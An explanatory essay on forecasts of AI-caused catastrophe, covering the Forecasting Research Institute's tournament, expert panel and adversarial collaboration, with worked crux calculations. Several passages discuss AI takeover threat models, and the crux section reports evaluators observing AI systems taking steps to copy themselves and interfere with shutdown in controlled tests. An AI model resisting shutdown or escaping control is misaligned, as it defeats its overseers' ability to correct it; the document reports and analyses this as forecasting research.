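The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for 2030 is 200 times as high. The gap is smaller for the later date, so the two groups seem to disagree partly about timing. A survey after the tournament also suggests this. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' median was a little more than twice the superforecasters', compared with about nine times for 2100 without the assumption. This is weak evidence, because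 only 23 experts answered and the follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

The teams' written arguments contain other disagreements. People with low estimates often stressed that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. People with high estimates listed means such as engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and added that an AI system might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places matters much more for a question about 5,000 survivors than for one about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A minister responsible for a country of 70 million people would probably care about both.

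The two groups also made similar choices when the institute asked them to divide resources among the various risks. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters made one exception, putting nuclear weapons first when they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was spending anything yet. The eightfold disagreement may not have mattered for a government deciding where its next small grant should go.

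### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that although the tournament paid participants to persuade each other, neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing weak evidence about the distant future as Bayes' rule prescribes. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will ever prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

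The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts also has a possible non-psychological explanation. Someone who thinks the danger begins with systems far beyond today's would expect the next few years to be ordinary and later ones terrible. The fact that people overestimated how worried others were is better evidence for the psychological account, though it doesn't show which side was wrong about AI.

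The tournament's format probably made things worse. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants describe arguing in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous users. One waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind the disagreements. A commenter also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median of a few dozen people with a particular background, and another set of AI experts could easily have produced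 a different median.

A better format may not be enough, given how little the participants in the institute's much more intensive 2023 project converged.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. These 38 questions covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

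The median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, which supports pooling forecasts on questions like these. But individual participants did no better than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, and even the medians did not beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on both.

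Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three AI benchmarks (tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading), the superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Progress on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air also fell far short of both medians, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate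 for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

The AI results are a weak reason to give the worried camp more weight. The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying that ratio by the ratios for the three benchmarks gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the multiplication assumes four independent results, and all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Even if the odds were sound, they would concern the speed of AI progress, and a group can be right about benchmarks but wrong about whether fast progress kills people.

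The institute tested whether accuracy on short-run questions was related to views about long-run risk. It sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters are as likely to be sceptical as worried, Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions would leave the balance between the two camps roughly unchanged.

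More results of the same kind may not help much either. The tournament's organisers found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. People who make the same prediction get the same score, so only short-run questions on which the two groups disagree can show which group forecasts better. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and experts and superforecasters disagree on at least one of them. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

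Forecasts could also be weighted by reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, and this would favour the sceptics. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. However, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Rewarding people for anticipating the majority also gives a poor score to anyone who is right when the majority is wrong.

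Forecasters with a good record on AI capabilities may not do as well on the rest of the problem. Nardo (2026) argues this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, using the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Forecasting catastrophe requires predicting both what AI systems will be able to do and how governments and companies will react. For now, people give the two camps equal weight by default because they lack evidence for any other weights, and a briefing that does this ought to say so.

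### A panel of experts on AI

The institute's newer project surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Panelists often give a 25th and a 75th percentile along with their middle estimate, which lets the researchers separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. In the first three survey waves, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%.

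As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement is within professions. A minister can't get a balanced range of views by inviting one economist and one computer scientist.

The waves published in 2026 include questions on security, the economy, robotics, timelines, risks and benefits. In Wave 8, from April and May, panelists were asked again how important AI will be by 2040, a question they had answered the previous summer. They used a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. The groups seem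 to have moved closer together after nine months of news than they did after four months of argument in 2022, although the 2022 subject, whether AI will kill people, is harder to agree on than AI's importance. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

Wave 9, from May and June, covered catastrophe, defined much as in the 2022 tournament. The panelists gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' medians for both scenarios in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and their medians without any scenario in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

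| Median expert: AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is more useful than a single median because it identifies an assumption and shows how much that assumption matters. Panelists on both sides said that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

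The text of the institute's summary gives no quartiles for the catastrophe forecasts, however, so a reader can't tell how much the experts still disagree once they all assume rapid progress. If most of them are close to 10%, they mainly disagree about the speed of AI progress. If half are near 1% and the rest near 30%, they also disagree about what fast progress would lead to, and a minister would have to look into that as well. The panel's median for 2100, with no scenario specified, is 5%, less than half the 12% given by the AI experts in 2022, even though AI has since advanced faster than most people predicted. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited different people, which shows how much an "expert median" depends on who is invited.

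The institute now also publishes forecasts by an ensemble of four AI models, and for these it does give the range. In September 2026 the ensemble's median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with individual models between 1.5% and 7.5%. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unknown how far that skill extends to less ordinary ones. That uncertainty applies to these forecasts, because a question about the end of civilisation is far from ordinary.

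Wave 10, from June and July, dealt with benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Anyone who uses Wave 9 to argue for slowing AI down has to weigh these losses against the lower risk of catastrophe. Panelists who agree about the risk could still disagree about whether to slow down.

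### Testing the median against the Millennium Prize problems

The panel's forecasts about mathematics show the disagreement that a median leaves out. In August and September 2025, panelists estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in the field, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

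In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. If these results count as a yes, the median forecast for 2030 has a squared error of 0.64, the upper quartile 0.25 and the lower quartile 0.81. One such result doesn't prove the median forecaster wrong, because even events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and fewer than a quarter expected 90% or more. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

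On these two questions, the upper quartile was more informative than the median. A research minister who saw only "20% by 2030" could reasonably have set the matter aside for a few years. Knowing that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more would have given the minister a reason to prepare. But always trusting the upper quartile would be a bad rule. The 2022 participants who were most optimistic about cheap green hydrogen were the furthest from the truth, and nobody knew in 2025 whether the high forecasts for mathematics would also be wrong.

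The panelists' reasons were more useful than any percentile. High forecasters often mentioned a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was within a year or 18 months of solving a problem later identified as Navier–Stokes. Low forecasters often argued that systems built on current methods can apply known techniques but can't develop the new concepts that such problems demand. That assumption is contested, and somebody could have tracked it by checking every few months whether AI had produced any mathematics that experts regarded as new. Other low forecasters were considering the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Their forecasts were partly about the award process, and the median mixed them with forecasts about AI.

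In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low, including a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027.

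Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many were Todd's own, so this is a weaker test than the institute's scoring of the tournament. It also covers a period in which progress sped up, which favors forecasters who habitually predict fast progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. A minister might reasonably conclude that the panel's median dates for AI capabilities have been too late and should be read with that in mind. This doesn't mean that the panel's medians for catastrophe are too low by the same factor, but the Wave 9 table suggests which way they would move, because a panelist who comes to expect the rapid scenario should move towards the bottom row.

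### How a vote became a probability

Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the scenario that best described the previous years. Their average estimate was 23%. When the institute released the panel's first results in November 2025, its white paper incorrectly described this figure as the average expert's probability that the world in 2030 would most closely match the "rapid" scenario.

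After a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the problem, a blogger who writes as titotal explained why the difference matters. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to pick it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. An honest forecast of the panel's verdict is therefore well above the panelist's own belief, and the survey's question was even further from that belief because it asked for a share of votes.

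Two people with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%. One might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the panel to agree unanimously on whether it happened. The other might be certain that progress won't be rapid but expect 23% of the panelists to call it rapid anyway. Only the first person's belief would give a government reason to prepare more urgently.

Some panelists probably misread the question as well, and correcting the report can't fix their answers. The text ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering a different question from the one asked.

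The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism, changed the wording wherever the figure appeared in the paper, and amended its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Under the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger defended the form of the question, saying that researchers can score a forecast of votes, whereas people may still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He added that the paper's main findings rested on other evidence, and titotal agreed that the rest of the paper stood. titotal proposes asking people directly what they believe and adding a separate question about the panel's votes for scoring. That seems right, since a minister needs the answer to the direct question.

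The panel still uses questions about its own future opinions. In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and, if so, expected this agreement in 2050. A newspaper could easily repeat the same mistake by shortening that to "experts expect AGI by 2050".

Summaries can also lose information even when every figure in them is correct. Wave 5 asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, and the institute's blog post called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them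 had also explained why an early win for AI would mean little. Their reasons were that the human score came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions were about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and developers could keep entering models until one scored well by luck.

The complaint is partly fair. The blog post mentioned that people debated how significant the milestone was, but it left out their reasons, which were in the full report. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer, and an AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026, much earlier than any group had predicted. The superforecasters' doubts about the test may still be valid, but someone who read only the blog post would not have known which doubts to check.

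### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to these forecasts altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways of estimating a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for the behaviour of future AI systems. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which they don't think becomes more reliable when expressed as a number.

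They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill at forecasting very rare events, and simple arithmetic supports them. The 2022 experts gave a 97% chance that the century would end without an extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%. If no such extinction happens, the result would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of which group forecast better.

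The tournament produced more evidence for the objection. Members of the public surveyed by the institute gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected the experts and superforecasters less, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion could point to a test of it. Even an effect a thousandth as strong would account for the whole gap between the two groups.

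Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to using extinction probabilities to justify policy. They recommend measures that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Narayanan himself co-authored the panel's white paper, in which experts forecast electricity use, working hours and benchmark scores. People can check those forecasts within a few years, and the scoring of the 2022 tournament shows that the medians of such forecasts have some value.

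That advice doesn't help when a measure is expensive and the decision can't wait. A decision made then without naming a probability still implies one, as in Friedman and Zeckhauser's urn, but a state can't offer an implied probability as a reason to the people it restricts. Both points count against presenting the 3% or the 0.38% without the arguments that produced it.

The objection may apply less to comparisons between scenarios than to the percentages themselves. In 2022, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 multiplied the superforecasters' median for extinction by about four and the experts' by three. In 2026, moving from slow to rapid progress multiplied the panel's median for catastrophe by five. The questions differ, so the match is loose, but groups whose estimates were ninefold apart gave fairly similar answers about how much the arrival of advanced AI would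 multiply the risk. A minister who trusts none of the percentages could still use this similarity to justify funding better measurement of how fast AI is advancing.

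## Adversarial collaboration between opposed experts

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would shift each of their views. The experts work out for themselves why they differ, whereas forecasting panels collect each expert's probabilities separately and leave researchers to work out the reasons afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration with the concerned and sceptical camps on AI risk in April and May 2023.

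### Where the method comes from

Scientists usually argue through separate papers and replies, and each side picks the tests it prefers. In slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), the psychologist Cory Clark listed studies in which scientists' existing beliefs and political views influenced how they judged their own and their colleagues' work. Opponents who design a test together are less able to favor their own views, because each can object to a biased method before anyone has seen the results.

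The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, and in 2001 he published a well-known example with his opponent Ralph Hertwig and an arbiter, Barbara Mellers. Kahneman's earlier research had shown that people who read a description of a woman named Linda often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig believed the error would disappear if researchers asked about frequencies (how many of 100 such women?) and worded the question more clearly. Asking about frequencies did not eliminate the error, but combining Hertwig's wording with a shorter list of options did. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted the results differently in the same paper.

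Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the usual rules of adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Each side must show it can state the other's view fairly. Before any data come in, both sides agree on which results would change each side's view, and a neutral umpire often enforces the agreement. Their co-author Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, leads a University of Pennsylvania project that promotes such collaborations.

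Experts who collaborate with their opponents seldom convert each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, largely because of long arguments over methods, but thought the research was better for it. About a third reported changing their beliefs, and one remarked that people just open their minds "a little wider". The survey covered only projects that had finished or nearly finished, so it can't be used to estimate how often opponents give up.

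### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Rosenberg's team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

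All the participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in when written discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

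The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. The best of these 33 quick questions led to four longer ones, which took participants about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers used these answers and each participant's overall estimate to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

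By the end, the concerned median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptical median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. This small change owed a lot to outside events. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had come out just before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them saying they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason.

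Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the split. The camps might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or reasoned differently about the world in general.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the list each camp wrote for the other mostly matched the other's own. But the sceptics' list of arguments for concern left out the one at the top of the concerned camp's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed out this important omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary.

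### Measuring what would change one person's mind

A question is a good crux for someone if its answer could change their estimate substantially and if they are unsure what the answer will be. Value of information combines these two conditions in one number. Suppose a participant gives catastrophe a probability p and would revise it to q after learning something. The size of the revision is the relative entropy, D:

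D = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is zero if the estimate stays the same and increases as q moves away from p. It measures how much better the participant would expect to score with the new estimate than with the old one, under a rule that scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The value of information weights the two possible revisions by their probabilities:

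value of information = P(crux happens) × D(if it happens) + P(crux doesn't happen) × D(if it doesn't)

The most informative thing anyone could learn is whether the catastrophe itself will happen. The value of learning this is the entropy of the original estimate p, −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). Dividing a crux's value by this maximum gives a percentage. The table shows the calculation for two examples from Rosenberg and colleagues, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening.

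| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| D if the crux happens | 0.1234 | 0.0175 |
| D if it doesn't | 0.0057 | 0.0023 |
| Value of information | 0.0292 | 0.0053 |
| Maximum possible value | 0.5623 | 0.0560 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

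The shares of 5.2% and 9.5% agree with the results of Rosenberg and colleagues, who found that the median share for each participant's single best question was 5.29% in the concerned camp and 9.53% among the sceptics.

The concerned participant's figure is only 5% because they expect the news that would cut their estimate from 25% to 6.2% just one time in five. Otherwise, their estimate rises by less than five points. The sceptic's percentage is higher only because a person at 1% has much less uncertainty to remove. In absolute terms, the concerned participant expects to learn more than five times as much as the sceptic.

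The organisers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. The formula for D alone gives the opposite ranking, with about 0.0004 for the smaller rise and 0.0034 for the larger one. Dividing each value by its maximum gives about 5% and 0.8%, which restores the ranking the organisers wanted. An adviser comparing cruxes across camps should therefore say which version of the measure a ranking uses.

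Some alarming events would matter to a minister but wouldn't help to settle the dispute over extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a package of the project's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that AI would be involved in half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened, Eve's estimate would still be 3%, so the value of information is zero.

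### Measuring what would narrow the gap

Two people can both learn a lot from an answer and end up further apart. Value of discrimination measures whether an answer is likely to bring them closer together. It starts from the gap between their estimates, a and b, which is the relative entropy from a to b added to the relative entropy from b to a. This sum simplifies to

gap = (a − b) × (ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) − ln(b ÷ (1 − b)))

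or the difference in probability multiplied by the difference in the logarithm of the odds. The value of discrimination is today's gap minus the gap expected after the answer arrives. The organisers combined the two people's probabilities for the crux using the geometric mean of odds. A positive result means that the pair should converge, and a negative one that they should move apart.

The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI systems can devise effective ways of copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Evaluators have since seen AI systems do parts of this in controlled tests, including steps towards copying themselves and interfering with attempts to shut them down.

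Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with the pair who had the median result on this question, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

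Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22%. With that probability, the formula gives an expected gap of 1.07, about 5% smaller than today's. In percentage points, the gap would shrink by about 1.0. The study's figure of 1.22 points comes from applying the 5% reduction to the original 22.7.

Most of this convergence comes from the case where evaluators find nothing, because Yael becomes less worried and Blake's view stays the same. If evaluators do find the abilities, the two end up further apart. Good evidence here would move both of them in the same direction by very different amounts, rather than toward the middle as people often expect.

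The result also depends heavily on combining the two people's probabilities. Using only Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. This is true of consistent forecasts in general, because anyone who expects evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction on average should already have moved it. One of the most extreme sceptics noticed this after asking on a call how likely the events of the next seven years were to change their own forecast. This participant put the chance at perhaps 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They concluded that their forecast was too low and raised it tenfold.

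For Yael and Blake, the question narrows the gap because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points wouldn't change. An adviser looking for tests that could bring two camps together should look for events to which the camps give different probabilities, as well as events both find important.

### What each camp was waiting for

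Counting its quick and longer versions together, the question about dangerous abilities was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, far more than any other question. The table shows median answers to several questions, all with deadlines around 2030. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always fit together arithmetically.

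| Event | Chance of event: concerned / sceptical | Concerned estimate if it happens / doesn't | Sceptical estimate if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
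| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For each camp, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible, but it gives a minister little to watch for, because the evidence isn't identified. The camps also had little trust in each other's judgement, since the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change at all if the named safety researchers became less worried.

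That question was also the one most likely to increase disagreement between the camps. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers changed their minds, or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Since both thought a change of mind unlikely, their expected disagreement rises by about 10%.

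The lists otherwise hardly overlap. The concerned camp mostly wanted to know about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone and whether AI systems would seek power, for instance by interfering in an election. Research that answers one camp's questions could easily fail to change the other's views.

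Several subjects that dominate public debate, including faster American economic growth and compulsory testing, had no value as cruxes for the median person in either camp. Participants may still have thought testing was useful. Most seem to have considered why a government would pass a testing law, and one reason might be that AI had become more frightening. The greater risk from AI in that case could cancel out the law's benefit, so a minister can't use a crux ranking to judge which policies work.

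The question about mathematics covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, among others. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve such a problem than the concerned participants did, but neither group expected a solution to change their estimates of catastrophic risk much. A dramatic advance in AI can therefore leave the disagreement about catastrophe almost unchanged.

Even the best shared crux has problems. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would worry them because it would mean faster progress, while others said it would reassure them because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic objected that a system might pass "only barely", and the wording allows that. An AI system that rents a server and starts a second copy of itself is much less dangerous than one that breaks into secure data centres and survives there.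 A government using the question as a warning sign would have to specify which of these it means.

### Agreement over a thousand years

No event by 2030 could have closed most of the gap. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. So the organisers also asked about the more distant future and a wider range of harms. These harms were extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

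| At least one of these harms from AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned camp gave a 40% chance of at least one of these harms and the sceptics gave 30%. The totals are close, but the concerned camp expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expect most of it later. The camps also worry about different harms. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would use AI this century to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, which was twice the concerned median. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned camp's was 12%. A briefing that reported only the 30% and 40% would make the camps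 seem to agree more than they do, as averaging can.

The dispute is partly about timing. Participants named the year in which they would expect AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

The camps mostly agreed about the technology itself. The concerned camp gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI taking control. In interviews and written comments, they argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful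 AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned camp.

The disagreement also remained under a broader definition of catastrophe. The two sides' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

### Different starting points

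Some of the remaining disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future tend to be wrong, while the concerned participants reasoned from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species hundreds of thousands of years old, whereas the concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

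A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". A sceptic lists the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and a concerned participant lists the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items, each with a 50% chance. The probability of extinction is about 3% by the sceptic's method and about 97% by the other. Two people could therefore agree on how hard every step is and still reach very different estimates of extinction risk. This argument was missing from the sceptics' summary.

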